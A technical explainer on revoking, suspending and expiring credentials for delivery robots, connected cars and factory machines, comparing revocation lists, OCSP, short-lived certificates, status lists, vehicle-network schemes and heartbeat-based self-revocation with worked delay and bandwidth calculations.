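Real error rates could be lower or higher. IPEK's come from simulations with at least 10% attackers, and fewer attackers would mean fewer false ratings. But the 0.9% built up in less than 17 minutes, and a vehicle that drives all day gives the detector many more chances to make a mistake.

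A second, independent check makes a confirmed accusation much more likely to be correct. If an inspection confirms 90% of correct accusations and 1% of false ones, about 8.5 misbehaving vehicles and 0.9 honest ones remain, so nine out of ten confirmed accusations are correct. The two checks have to fail for different reasons, because ten witnesses who all misjudge the same reflection on a wet road are hardly better than one.

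### Suspending on suspicion

The authority needs time for the second check, and a suspension can limit the harm in the meantime. Suppose that a wrongful suspension costs €20 in lost deliveries, a wrongful revocation costs €500 because a technician has to fetch the robot and install a new credential, and a misbehaving robot that keeps its credential causes €1,000 of damage on average. For the 100 or so machines that the detector flagged in the example, the sums are:

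- Suspending them all prevents about €9,500 of damage and costs €1,800 in wrongful suspensions.
- Revoking them all prevents the same damage but costs €45,000.
- Revoking only those that fail the second check costs about €450 in wrongful revocations and prevents €8,500 of damage.

The best policy in this case is to suspend on the first suspicion and revoke after confirmation. The calculation assumes that a machine can stay safe without its credential. If a robot needs the credential to leave a building or to reach its supervisor, a wrongful suspension may cost far more than €20.

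CATS follows a similar policy. A report from another vehicle lowers the suspect vehicle's reputation and places a warning flag on the suspect. If its reputation falls below a threshold, the vehicle goes on probation, during which other vehicles still check its data but don't use it for driving. The authority revokes the vehicle's certificates only if another report arrives in a separate time window (20 seconds long in the tests) while the flag is still active. In one simulated case, another vehicle reported a faulty sensor after 2 seconds, and the revocation followed 37 seconds later.

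Asavisanu and colleagues compared this design with one that had no probation, using simulated traffic in Boston. With 5% of vehicles misbehaving, probation cut the share of bad messages that got through from 0.60% to 0.05%, while the share of good messages that vehicles rejected stayed at 0.68%. Like IPEK's, this simulation left out lost messages, but its results suggest that a quick, reversible reaction can provide most of the protection before the authority has enough evidence to revoke a credential.

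Easy suspension also makes false reports more attractive. False reports can also be accidental, since a car with a faulty sensor may report every car around it because their readings differ from its own. CATS therefore limits how often each vehicle can make a negative report. Two colluding vehicles can still get an honest one banned, but the ban is designed to end well before either of them can make another negative report.

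Revocation normally requires proof, but the authority should revoke a certificate on reasonable suspicion that its private key has been stolen. A thief may have copied the key without leaving a trace, and no later inspection can show that it is still secret.

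## How certificates are suspended, revoked or left to expire

To revoke a robot's certificate, the authority has to get every relying party to refuse it. The authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, answer queries about individual ones, or issue short-lived certificates and decline to renew the robot's. The methods differ in their worst-case delay and in what happens when the robot or the relying party is offline.

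### Revocation lists

A certificate revocation list is a signed, dated file listing the serial numbers of certificates an authority has revoked. The apartment building's server downloads the list and turns away any robot whose certificate is on it. Like a certificate, the list can pass through untrusted servers.

Each list states when the next one is due. Suppose the authority issues a list every p hours, each list remains valid for w hours, and a download takes t_f. The worst-case delay is then

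T = p + t_f

if the relying party fetches every new list on time, and

T = w + t_f

if it keeps each list until it lapses. An authority may well set w longer than p, so that one failed publication doesn't leave everybody without a valid list. With hourly lists that are valid for 24 hours, the delay is therefore an hour for one building and a day for another. Cooper and colleagues require a "suitably recent" list and leave the exact meaning to local policy.

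An attacker who controls the building's network can keep delivering the previous list, whose signature is still valid, so only w limits the delay during an attack. The authority can publish an emergency list ahead of schedule, but a relying party that already has a valid list has no reason to look for it.

Each entry is about 40 bytes, including a serial number of up to 20 bytes and a date. If the authority has revoked 1,000 certificates in a fleet of 100,000 machines, the list is about 40 kB, and a relying party that fetches it hourly downloads about 1 MB a day. The authority can reduce these downloads with delta lists, which contain only the changes since an earlier complete list. It can also split the list by reason, so that a door controller can fetch the short list of stolen keys every few minutes and the rest once a day. It can withdraw a whole production batch by revoking the intermediate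 certificate that signed the batch. Mozilla, for example, treats all certificates signed by a revoked intermediate as revoked.

A relying party that goes offline can use its last revocation list until w has passed. After that it has to fail closed or fail open. If it fails open, it accepts a revoked certificate until the connection returns or the certificate expires.

### Online status queries

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the relying party asks about one certificate at a time. It sends the serial number to a server called a responder, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The worst-case delay is

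T = v + t_q

where v is the greatest age of an answer that the relying party accepts and t_q is the time a query takes. If the responder signs a fresh answer for every query, v is zero and the delay is usually well under a second. Many responders instead sign answers in advance and reuse them for hours or days, because this is cheaper, and v grows accordingly.

Each answer is about 1 kB, so a building that checks ten robots a day needs about 10 kB a day, far less than if it received a 40 kB list every hour. The two methods use the same amount of data at roughly 1,000 checks a day.

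Cooper and colleagues point out that the relying party also has to trust the responder, whereas it does not have to trust the server that hosts a revocation list. Each query also reveals where someone is using a certificate. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) counts this among the main drawbacks of OCSP on the web, where the query tells a third party which website someone is visiting.

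If the relying party is offline, it gets no answer. Stapling is one way round this. The robot fetches a signed answer about its own certificate and presents it along with the certificate, so the lift in the basement can check the robot without a connection. A robot with a revoked certificate will keep presenting its last good answer until that answer expires, so the delay is again v.

### Certificates that expire within hours or days

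If the authority issues certificates with a lifetime L and stops renewing one, every relying party refuses it after at most

T = L + c

where c is how far the relying party's clock may be slow. The worst case occurs when the authority makes its decision just after a renewal. The relying party doesn't have to download anything, since the expiry date is in the certificate, and it can be offline indefinitely as long as its clock is right. A clock that resets to an old date after a power cut would accept certificates that have long expired.

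The robot, however, has to be online regularly. If it renews its certificate at age r and loses its connection just before a renewal, the certificate stays valid for another L − r. With L = 24 hours and a renewal every 8 hours, the certificate always stays valid through a 16-hour outage. To stay valid through a three-day outage with the same renewal schedule, certificates have to last 80 hours, but a thief could then also use a stolen key for up to 80 hours.

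Frequent renewal shifts the data volume from the relying parties to the authority. If a fleet of 100,000 machines renews three times a day, the authority must issue 300,000 signatures each day and, at about 1 kB per certificate, 300 MB of certificates. Looker and colleagues cite this extra load as the main disadvantage. The load is modest for a large operator, but the issuing service has to be as reliable as the fleet.

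A robot whose certificate has expired also needs another way to identify itself when it requests a new one, or a technician has to visit it. Cooper and colleagues allow for certificates that last as long as the device and link its serial number to its key. The renewal server can accept such a certificate while doors and lifts reject it. The authority can't rely on expiry to end this long-lived certificate, so it has to keep a revocation list for it.

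### Compact status lists

A status list records each credential's status in one or two bits. When the authority issues a credential, it includes the address of a list and the credential's position in that list. The relying party downloads the list, verifies its signature and reads the entry at that position.

Two standards define such lists. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) is the version from W3C, the web standards body. The IETF's version, by Looker and colleagues, is for signed tokens, a kind of credential common in web services. The IETF has approved it but was still editing it for publication in mid-2026. Neither version can directly replace the revocation list of an ordinary X.509 certificate, so a robot would normally need a separate credential to use either.

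The W3C list has at least 131,072 positions, or 16 kB of single bits, and compresses well as long as most bits are the same. Longley and colleagues put the compressed size of a list for 100,000 credentials, a few hundred of them revoked, at less than a few hundred bytes. This is slightly optimistic, because 300 revoked credentials at random positions take at least about 370 bytes on average with any compression method. With 1,000 revocations the minimum is about 1 kB, a small fraction of the 40 kB that the same entries take in a conventional list. For a fleet with a handful of revocations, the conventional list is just as small.

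The delay depends on how often the authority updates the list, every u minutes, and on how long the relying party keeps its copy, which the list can specify as a "time to live" (ttl). In the worst case, the relying party downloads the old list just before the new one appears:

T = u + ttl.

Looker and colleagues recommend this way of caching because it spreads the load on the server. For critical uses, they describe an alternative in which the relying party counts the ttl from when the authority issued the list. If u and ttl are both 15 minutes, this cuts the worst case from 30 minutes to little more than 15. A separate expiry time limits how long the relying party may use the list if it can't get a new one.

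Before going offline, a relying party can download all of an authority's lists, using a directory that the IETF version provides. Or the robot can carry the signed list, as with stapling. The IETF version recommends that a relying party refuse the credential if it can't complete the check.

The W3C version counts the bits in each byte from the left and the IETF version counts them from the right, a difference that is easy to miss. Software that uses the wrong order reads the status of a different robot, so it may let in a revoked robot or refuse a valid one.

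The following table compares the four methods for a fleet of 100,000 machines with 1,000 revocations. It assumes that the relying party fetches new lists on time and that lists stay valid for 24 hours.

| Method | Worst-case delay online | Data | If the relying party is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly revocation list | 1 hour | 40 kB per list | Works for up to 24 hours |
| Online query with fresh answers | About a second | 1 kB per check | No answer |
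| 24-hour certificates | 24 hours | None for the relying party | Works as long as the clock is right |
| Status list, 15-minute updates | 15 to 30 minutes | 1 to 16 kB per list | Works for up to 24 hours |

### How suspension is encoded and lifted

A conventional revocation list records a suspension as an ordinary entry with the reason "certificate hold". Relying parties treat the certificate as revoked while the entry is there. An earlier version of the standard had an additional field that could carry instructions for handling a held certificate, but Cooper and colleagues dropped it from their version.

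The authority lifts the hold by leaving the certificate out of its next complete list. In a delta list, a missing entry means only that nothing has changed, so the authority must list the certificate with the reason "remove from CRL". It must do this even if the hold began and ended between two complete lists, since some relying parties may have seen the hold in an earlier delta.

Support for delta lists is optional, so two buildings can treat the same robot differently. Suppose the authority issues a complete list every week and a delta every hour. It suspends a robot on Tuesday, an hour before the complete list comes out, and reinstates it on Wednesday. A building that checks the deltas lets the robot in again within about an hour, while one that checks only complete lists keeps it out until the following Tuesday. If the authority had instead suspended the robot just after the complete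 list came out, the second building would have kept letting it in throughout the suspension.

In the W3C version, a credential can have one bit for revocation and another for suspension, so an employee who lifts a suspension can't accidentally cancel a revocation that a colleague has entered in the meantime. The IETF version uses a single value for each credential (0 for valid, 1 for invalid and 2 for suspended), so the authority's software has to prevent that mistake.

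Once the authority is satisfied that a suspended robot's fault is gone, it changes the status of the robot's certificate. The robot keeps the same key and certificate, and can use them again with each relying party as soon as that party has fetched the update. The delay formulas also apply to reinstatement, so a robot may be unable to get through a door for an hour after it is reinstated.

To replace a revoked certificate, the robot generates a new key pair, proves its identity with something other than the old certificate, and receives a new certificate. In the IETF version, a reissued credential must also get a new position in the status list. If someone may have tampered with the robot, the authority should check its software before issuing the new credential, because otherwise the attacker may obtain that one too.

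Looker and colleagues advise authorities to consider whether to revoke a credential and issue a new one rather than suspend it, to protect the holder's privacy. A public suspension reveals more about the holder than a simple invalid status. For a private car, it might show that the owner had let the insurance lapse. For a company's delivery robot, privacy matters less than the cost of sending a technician.

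### Messages signed during a suspension

A hold causes trouble when someone checks a signature later. Suppose that the authority suspends a robot's certificate from 10:00 to 14:00 and the robot signs a delivery receipt at noon. A customer who checks at 13:00 rejects the receipt because the certificate is suspended. An insurer who checks the next day accepts it, because the complete list no longer shows that there was ever a hold.

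Old signatures are easier to check after a permanent revocation than after a temporary hold. The entry for a revoked certificate can include an "invalidity date", when the authority knows or suspects the key stopped being secure, which may be earlier than the revocation. Anyone checking an old signature can then see whether it was made before or after that date. When an authority lifts a hold, no entry remains to record such a date.

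As an optional solution, both status-list standards let the relying party request the list as it stood at a given time. Under the W3C version, the authority chooses the precision, such as hourly or daily, so a 40-minute suspension can fall between two hourly records. Under the IETF version, a simple file server may ignore the requested time and return the current list, so the relying party has to check that the list it receives was valid at the requested time. Looker and colleagues recommend against offering this function without strong reasons, again because of privacy.

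The relying party also has to know when the robot signed the message, because a thief with the robot's key can backdate a message to before the hold began. Buildings and customers should therefore record when each message arrived and what the certificate's status was then. An operator that later needs to prove what its robots were allowed to do can't work that out from the current revocation list.

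Short-lived certificates largely avoid the problem. If the authority suspends the robot by not renewing its certificate, the last certificate remains valid until it expires, and no valid certificate covers the rest of the suspension. That gap is permanent, but a suspension shorter than L may end before the last certificate expires and so leave no trace.

### The US and European vehicle networks

Connected cars switch between pseudonyms, so each car needs many certificates, and an authority that revokes a car has to deal with all of them. The United States and Europe have chosen opposite methods, which Scopelliti and colleagues call active and passive revocation, respectively.

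In the design of the US Security Credential Management System, the authority distributes revocation lists to all vehicles. The system's developers planned for each car to have 20 pseudonym certificates a week, each valid for one week, and to hold up to three years' supply, or 3,120 certificates. Listing these individually for 10,000 revoked cars would take more than 31 million entries, or over 300 MB even at 10 bytes each.

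The design avoids this with linkage values. Two separate linkage authorities each create a secret seed for every car, and each seed changes from week to week:

s(i + 1) = H(s(i))

where i is the week and H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The linkage value in the car's certificate number j for that week combines the two seeds:

LV(i, j) = E(s₁(i), j) ⊕ E(s₂(i), j)

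Here E encrypts the number j with a seed as the key, and ⊕ combines the two results bit by bit. Without the seeds, the values look random, and nobody can tell that two certificates belong to the same car.

To revoke the car, the authority publishes the car's two seeds for the current week. Any vehicle can then compute the car's linkage values for this week and all later ones, but not for earlier weeks, so its past journeys stay private. One entry of about 32 bytes covers all the car's remaining certificates, and the list for 10,000 cars shrinks to around 320 kB.

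The design splits the secrets so that no single authority can track a car. One body registers vehicles, another issues the pseudonym certificates and two more manage the seeds. *Blockchain-based Trust Management in Security Credential Management System for Vehicular Network* (Byun, Sarker and colleagues, 2025) explains that the design protects drivers even against an authority that follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should.

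The saving in data requires more computing time. For 10,000 revoked cars, a receiver has to calculate 200,000 linkage values for each week. Scopelliti and colleagues report that linkage values significantly increase the time it takes to decide whether to accept a message. A receiver could avoid most of this delay by calculating the values in advance and storing them in a table of about 1.8 MB, at 9 bytes per value. But it would need to extend the table with every new list, and a car that had been in a garage for a month would first have to download the list.

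In the European design, the authority puts the car's long-term credential on an internal blocklist, refuses to issue new pseudonym certificates and lets the existing ones expire. Other vehicles don't receive a list of revoked pseudonyms, so the delay depends on how many certificates the car has already stored. The European Commission's certificate policy of 2018 limits each certificate to one week but lets a car hold a supply for up to three months.

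In the worst case, others can thus keep accepting a revoked car's messages for three months. At the usual ten messages a second, a car driven for an hour a day would send about 3.3 million messages in that time. If cars could store only one week's worth of certificates, the number would fall to about 250,000.

The obvious remedy is to store fewer certificates, but that also has drawbacks. Cars would need to connect more often, and Scopelliti and colleagues warn that network traffic between vehicles and the authority would grow considerably. They also expect a greater risk of Sybil attacks, in which one vehicle uses several certificates at once to pose as several vehicles. A car that had been off the road all winter would have no valid certificates in spring, and other cars would ignore its warnings until it connected.

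For connected receivers, the US method is faster. But in both systems the revoked car can keep signing messages until its stored certificates expire. That can take up to three months in Europe and up to three years in the US, where any receiver without the latest list still accepts the messages. One way to set a much shorter limit for every receiver is to make the vehicle delete its own keys.

A company with a few thousand delivery robots could use the European method with much better results. The robots return to a depot every night, so they need certificates for only a day or two. There is no driver whose privacy needs protecting, so each robot needs only one certificate at a time.

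Researchers are also looking for ways to check a credential's status without revealing which credential it is. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) lets the holder prove mathematically that its credential is not on the list, without showing the credential's position. With the faster of two data structures, creating the proof on a desktop computer took a median of 372 milliseconds, and checking it took 3.7 milliseconds. The time needed to create a proof might be acceptable when a car enters a car park, but it is too long for a message every 100 milliseconds.

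### Robots and factory software

A robot and the systems around it may stay connected for weeks. If they check certificates only when they connect, a revocation has no effect on a connection that is already open. The worst-case delay then becomes

T = T_status + T_check

where T_status is the time until the new status arrives and T_check is the longest time between two checks of the same connection. With hourly lists and a check every 15 minutes, the delay is 75 minutes. Without repeated checks, it lasts until someone closes the connection.

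ROS 2, the most widely used open-source robot software, can protect its messages with the DDS Security standard. When two programs first find each other, they exchange certificates, verify them and agree on secret keys. After that, they use the keys to protect their messages and no longer need the certificates. Fast DDS and Cyclone DDS, two of the communication libraries that ROS 2 can use, accept a revocation list as a file. The operator has to get each new file onto every robot, and a program that reads the list only when it starts won't apply the new one until it restarts.

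DDS Security lets the security component report that an identity is no longer valid, so a library can end an open connection. This is simple when a certificate expires, because the software can set a timer, but to catch a revocation it has to keep reading new revocation lists. The other programs should also change their keys, because otherwise the excluded program can still decrypt any messages it intercepts.

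OPC UA, a standard for communication between factory machines, works in a similar way. Client and server check each other's certificates, including their revocation status, when they open a secure channel. The channel's keys expire after a set time, often an hour, and the client has to renew them. Client and server could check the certificates again at each renewal, but a particular product may not do this. Operators can find out by revoking a test machine's certificate while the machine is connected and measuring how long it can still send commands.

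Ending the connection can cause a hazard if the robot is moving, so the robot should treat the disconnection like a lost heartbeat and bring itself to a safe state.

RCAN's *Robot Identity Revocation*, part of an open specification for communication between robots, addresses several of these problems. Its registry marks each robot as active, suspended or revoked and broadcasts every revocation to all robots it can reach. Those robots must delete the revoked robot's key and reject its later messages, even if they were already in contact with it. A robot that misses the broadcast receives the revocation when it next queries the registry, at most an hour later.

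If the registry is unreachable, a robot may keep using its stored information for an hour by default. The specification doesn't make clear whether this hour begins at the last query or when the stored status expires, so the total may be one hour or two. After that, the robot goes into quarantine and accepts commands only from sources that share its network and owner.

This protects against strangers but not against RCAN's example of why revocation is needed, in which a compromised robot keeps commanding the others in a factory with 50 robots. That robot has the same owner as the others and is probably on the same network. If the factory loses its internet connection before the revocation arrives, the other robots will keep obeying it, even in quarantine. A stricter quarantine would block these commands but could also stop the factory whenever the registry failed.

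Other robots must still accept an emergency stop from a revoked robot, but they must reject all its other messages, including a command to resume. The reason given in RCAN is that the revoked robot may still be working and may have noticed a real danger. The exception makes sense for safety, but a thief can still stop the fleet with a key that the owner has revoked.

### Why websites are giving up online queries

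Public websites have moved away from online queries in the last few years. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. The industry's rules have made OCSP optional. They are also shortening the maximum lifetime of a certificate, from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. Revocation lists remain in use, and browser makers condense them and send them to users.

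Some of the reasons for this change apply to robots and others don't:

- *Privacy.* An OCSP query shows which website someone is visiting. For private cars, this is just as serious, since a query could show where the car is. The operator of a delivery robot already knows its location, though a building may not want to tell the robot's maker about every delivery.
- *Load.* At its peak, Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion queries a month, or 130,000 a second. If the roughly 5,000 delivery robots in the United States each passed 200 checks a day, they would cause about 12 queries a second, which a single server could answer.
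- *Missing answers.* Browsers usually accept a certificate if the responder doesn't reply, so an attacker can defeat the check by blocking the query. This applies even more to robots, which often work in places without a signal.
- *Automatic renewal.* A web server is almost always online and can renew its certificate at any time. A robot that inspects pipelines or works on a remote farm may be offline for days.

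The last difference is decisive for these machines. A six-day certificate lasts about 160 hours. If a robot renews it every three days, the certificate may have only 88 hours left, or less than four days, when an outage begins. It would expire during a week without a connection, even if nothing were wrong with the robot. A 47-day certificate would easily last the week, but a thief could use it for up to 47 days.

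Changing the method doesn't remove this conflict. If a relying party accepts a robot after neither has had contact with the authority for D days, it will also accept a robot whose certificate the authority revoked at the start of those D days. The worst-case revocation delay is therefore at least as long as the longest outage the operator wants the robot to keep working through. An offline status list that stays valid for a week can delay revocation by up to a week, just as a certificate that lasts a week can.

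The operator can still avoid this delay wherever there is a connection. A farm robot could have a ten-day certificate, renewed whenever it is online, while the depot gate and the cloud service check a status list every 15 minutes. If someone steals the robot, the gate and the cloud service refuse it within half an hour. Only the machines in the field, which have no connection, go on accepting it until the certificate expires. Before they carry out a dangerous command, those machines should require more than the certificate, such as confirmation from a person on site.

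## Revocation with a guaranteed time limit

With self-revocation, a revoked car disables its own keys instead of continuing to sign messages until its certificates expire. The keys sit in a protected chip, which stops signing when it receives an order from the revocation authority. But the order passes through the car's own computer, and an attacker who controls that computer can withhold it. A scheme from 2024 limits the revocation delay to a fixed time, such as one minute, even if the order is withheld.

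### Why an order to the chip is not enough

*REWIRE* (Förster, Löhr and colleagues, 2015) proposed self-revocation for connected cars. When the authority receives a report of a false message, it broadcasts a request containing the sender's pseudonym. Every car passes the request to its chip, and the chip that used this pseudonym deletes all its keys, including those for its other pseudonyms. The authority doesn't need to find out whose car it was, nor do receivers need to search a revocation list. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents. When a company's login service revokes an agent, it sends a signal that causes protected hardware to destroy the agent's keys.

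A car's chip has no radio and responds only to the onboard computer, which handles all network traffic. The computer can't read the chip's keys, but it can discard a request before the chip receives it.

Förster and colleagues therefore suggested sending regular keep-alive messages and having the chip delete its keys if none arrives for a long time. Scopelliti and colleagues point out that an attacker can let the keep-alive messages through and block only the revocation requests. The chip would also need a reliable clock to measure the time since the last message, and the protected hardware in today's vehicles often has none.

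### Putting the time and the revocations in one message

In Scopelliti and colleagues' scheme, the authority broadcasts a heartbeat containing the current time and the list of pseudonyms it is revoking. One signature covers both, so the onboard computer can't remove a pseudonym from the list and deliver the rest.

The chip keeps an internal time, now, which advances only when a heartbeat arrives. For a heartbeat with the timestamp t_hb and a validity window T_v, the chip does the following:

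1. It checks the signature and rejects the heartbeat if t_hb is less than now − T_v.
2. It sets now to t_hb, unless now is already later.
3. It disables its keys if one of its own pseudonyms is on the list.

The chip also puts its internal time on every message it signs. A receiving car rejects the message if this timestamp is more than T_v behind its own chip's internal time.

An attacker whose pseudonym is on the list loses the keys if the heartbeat reaches the chip. If the attacker withholds the heartbeat, the keys remain, but the chip's time stops advancing and other cars soon reject its messages as too old.

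### Why the limit is two windows

Suppose the authority revokes a pseudonym at the time t_rev. Heartbeats from then on contain the pseudonym, so the chip's internal time can't pass t_rev unless the chip disables its keys. Its messages therefore carry the timestamp t_rev at the latest. A receiver with the internal time now_r accepts them only while

now_r ≤ t_rev + T_v.

If the receiver's time were exact, the attack would end after one window. But the receiver also depends on heartbeats and may have missed some. The scheme assumes that an honest car is never more than one window behind the true time t, so

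t − T_v ≤ now_r ≤ t_rev + T_v

and therefore

t − t_rev ≤ 2 × T_v.

With a window of 30 seconds, the limit is 60 seconds. If the authority revokes a car at 12:00:00, an up-to-date receiver rejects its messages after 12:00:30, and one that is 30 seconds behind rejects them after 12:01:00. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the revoked car covers 900 metres in that minute, and at ten messages a second it signs 600. Under the European method of letting certificates expire, receivers might keep accepting its messages for three months.

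The limit applies only to the car's messages. The car itself can keep driving.

An additional rule lets the authority remove the pseudonym from the list after just one window. A chip disables its keys if it receives any message with a timestamp more than T_v ahead of its internal time. In the example, the revoked chip's time is stuck at 12:00:00 or earlier, so any heartbeat timestamped after 12:00:30 makes it disable its keys, even if the pseudonym is no longer on the list.

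If the authority removed the entry after only 20 seconds, the attacker could deliver the heartbeat from 12:00:25. The chip would accept it, find no entry and update its time, and the car would escape revocation.

The same window limits how old an ordinary message between cars may be. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 450 metres in 30 seconds, so a position report that old is useless for avoiding a collision. Cars can add a more precise timestamp from an ordinary clock to each message, but an attacker who controls the onboard computer can falsify it.

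### The test with 400 simulated vehicles

Scopelliti and colleagues tested the scheme on 400 simulated vehicles, 10% of them malicious, in two-hour runs. The authority sent a heartbeat every second, but the simulated network dropped 40% of the heartbeats and delayed another 40%. The window was 30 seconds, and the authority revoked a pseudonym every 10 seconds.

The researchers measured the time from each revocation to the last message that an honest vehicle accepted under the revoked pseudonym. The median was 17 seconds when the revoked vehicles were honest and delivered every heartbeat they received. Other vehicles can still accept messages from a cooperative vehicle after its revocation because messages it has already signed stay valid for a while.

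When malicious vehicles dropped every heartbeat that contained one of their pseudonyms, the median rose to 32 seconds, and 99% of revocations took effect within 40 seconds. A revocation would take the full 60 seconds only if the receiver were almost a whole window behind, which rarely happened even on such a poor network.

Two additions made evasion harder. The first was to encrypt the heartbeats, so that the onboard computer couldn't tell which ones to drop. The best attack the researchers found was then to deliver one heartbeat per window. Revocation rarely took longer than 30 seconds, and many of the chips had disabled themselves before the authority revoked them. The second addition had receivers use the list in the latest heartbeat as a small revocation list, which reduced the median from 32 to 20 seconds.

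These figures exclude pseudonyms that had stopped appearing in messages before they were revoked, so the typical delay across all revocations would be shorter. The prototype also signed messages with one key shared by all vehicles, which the researchers say may not be practical on real roads.

### List size and bandwidth

Since each entry stays on the list for only one window, the average length of the list is the rate of revocations multiplied by T_v. In the worst case that Scopelliti and colleagues modelled, the authority revokes about 13,500 pseudonyms a day in a network of 800, because attackers keep returning with new ones. With a window of 30 seconds, the average list has

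13,500 × 30 / 86,400 ≈ 5 entries.

The list's length varies, but the researchers calculate that it stays below 17 entries 99.99% of the time. By the same formula, a network with a million pseudonyms that revoked 1% of them each day would have three or four entries on its list at a time.

Each entry takes 64 bytes, the timestamp takes 8, and the signature takes at most 512. A heartbeat with 16 entries is about 1.5 kB, so sending one every second takes about 12 kilobits per second. One broadcast reaches every car in the area, so the authority's traffic doesn't grow with the number of cars. Receivers also don't need to check each message against a revocation list, which the US system requires.

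### What the proof covers

Scopelliti and colleagues verified the scheme with Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of events that would break a stated rule. The attacker in this model can read, delay, drop and replay every message, and the window can have any length. The program proved two statements about a car that the authority revokes at t_rev:

- No receiver accepts the car's messages once the receiver's own internal time has passed t_rev + T_v.
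- The car's chip processes no heartbeat with a timestamp later than t_rev + T_v.

The first statement covers only one window, measured by the receiver's internal time. The second window comes from assuming that honest cars are at most one window behind, which the program did not prove.

In a variant of the scheme, every chip has a trusted clock, and the program proves the full limit of two windows directly. Each chip disables its keys if its latest heartbeat is more than one window old. A revoked car can therefore sign messages for up to one window, and receivers may accept the last of them for another window. In the model, all clocks are perfectly synchronised, so a designer has to add the error of real clocks to the limit.

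Both versions assume that nobody has broken into the chip. An attacker who extracted the keys could put any time on a message, and the limit would no longer apply. *Scalable Attestation*, discussed below, deals with this kind of attack.

The authority also has to stop a revoked car from enrolling again. To do so, it needs to link the pseudonym to the car's long-term identity, which gives up some of the privacy that Förster and colleagues wanted to protect. In systems where each chip creates its own pseudonyms, the authority may be unable to make this link. Scopelliti and colleagues leave this conflict to future work.

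The scheme could work with both the US and the European vehicle networks, but only if every car had a suitable chip. In 2018, the chipmaker Infineon released a security chip certified for cars.

### Honest machines that lose coverage

A chip that receives no heartbeats can't distinguish between an onboard computer that is blocking them and a loss of reception in a tunnel. At 15 metres per second, a car takes 40 seconds to drive through a 600-metre tunnel. If there is no reception inside and the window is 30 seconds, the chip is 40 seconds behind when the car comes out, and the first up-to-date message from another car disables its keys. Although the car was working properly, the authority has to restore its credentials before others will accept its messages again.

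Parking causes the same problem. A chip can store the time of its last heartbeat, which helps if the car is off for only a few seconds. After a longer break, the car has to contact the authority to update its time and check whether it is still in good standing. With a 30-second window, it would have to do this for almost every trip.

An attacker could also jam the radio at a busy junction for slightly longer than the window. Scopelliti and colleagues argue that this adds little harm, because jamming would disconnect the cars under any scheme. But a car with an ordinary certificate could resume sending as soon as the jamming stopped, whereas a car under this scheme would first have to restore its credentials.

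If several cars wait in a tunnel without reception, their internal times all stop advancing, so they keep accepting one another's messages. If one of them is malicious and the authority revokes its credentials, the others may go on trusting it for longer than two windows. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies only if honest cars stay in contact.

Cars can pass heartbeats on to one another, which helps as long as someone nearby has reception. A longer window also helps, but it raises the limit. The heartbeat intervals in this table allow for 30 heartbeats per window, as in the simulation:

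| Longest outage an honest car can tolerate | Limit on the revocation delay | Distance at 15 m/s | Heartbeat interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1 minute | 0.9 km | 1 s |
| 150 s | 5 minutes | 4.5 km | 5 s |
| 300 s | 10 minutes | 9 km | 10 s |
| 900 s | 30 minutes | 27 km | 30 s |

A delivery robot that spends ten minutes in a basement without a signal would need the longest of these windows. A thief could then use a stolen robot's identity for up to half an hour, long enough to make a two-mile delivery at 5 mph.

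If the robot uses the same chip to secure its link to a supervisor, it also loses that link when the chip disables its keys, so it must stop safely by itself.

### Leases

A lease lets the chip use its keys only until a set time, so the authority has to renew it regularly. To revoke the machine's credentials, the authority stops renewing the lease. The chip needs a clock that the onboard computer can't change, but the authority doesn't have to deliver a list of revocations.

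The lease has to start at the right moment. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) gives a rule for computers in a large computing centre. Each computer sends a signed heartbeat that reports its condition, and the coordinating computers grant a lease if the report is clean. The computer then calculates the end of the lease as

t_end = t_sent + L − m

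where t_sent is the time at which it sent the heartbeat, L the length of the lease and m a safety margin.

For example, a robot sends its heartbeat at 12:00:00, and the grant for a 30-second lease arrives four seconds later. With a margin of 2 seconds, the lease ends at 12:00:28. The robot counts from when it sent the heartbeat, so a late grant only shortens the lease. If it counted from the arrival of the grant, an attacker in control of its onboard computer could hold back a grant for an hour and then use it.

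Leases also cause less disruption to uncompromised machines that lose their connection. A robot that comes out of the basement with an expired lease still has its keys and can ask for a new lease, so a lost connection works like a suspension. But the authority has to answer each machine separately. If 100,000 robots renewed their leases every 10 seconds, it would have to send 10,000 grants a second, whereas a single broadcast heartbeat can serve them all.

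### Heartbeats that expose physical tampering

An attacker usually has to switch a device off and take it apart to extract the keys from its chip. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a scheme that detects the attack from this interruption. In each period, one device in the network creates a new secret heartbeat, and the others pass it on. To receive it, a device has to prove that it has the previous one. A device that misses a period can't get the next heartbeat or any later one, and the others stop communicating with it.

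The heartbeat period must be no longer than half the time an attack takes. When an attacker switches off a device, it may already hold the heartbeat for the next period, so the attack has to last long enough for the device to miss a later one.

The scheme therefore covers the attack that self-revocation doesn't cover. It can't replace revocation, though, because a device that stays online and sends false sensor readings still receives heartbeats.

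It also excludes healthy devices that lose contact. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer simulated devices that moved at random around a square kilometre, with a radio range of 50 metres and settings meant to detect attacks lasting more than 10 minutes. With 60 devices, the network wrongly excluded one after 2.4 days on average. With about 90, this took 65 days, because the devices met more often. The usual cause was a single device that had met no others for a whole period. Only a longer period, not faster computers or radios, would have given that device more time to meet another.

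### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

The machine can also present the heartbeat with its credential, so that the relying party can check how old the heartbeat is. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes such a scheme for software agents that start other agents. If an operator shuts down the first agent, the others may keep working with credentials that are valid for another hour. The scheme limits this by also requiring a recent heartbeat from the agent that started them.

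For delivery robots, the depot's server could take the place of the first agent. The scheme would then work as follows:

1. The depot signs a new heartbeat at a regular interval Δ, such as every 10 seconds, and sends it to its robots.
2. At an apartment block, a robot signs the door's random number together with the latest heartbeat and returns both with its credential.
3. The door checks the signatures, checks that the credential belongs to this depot, and compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock.

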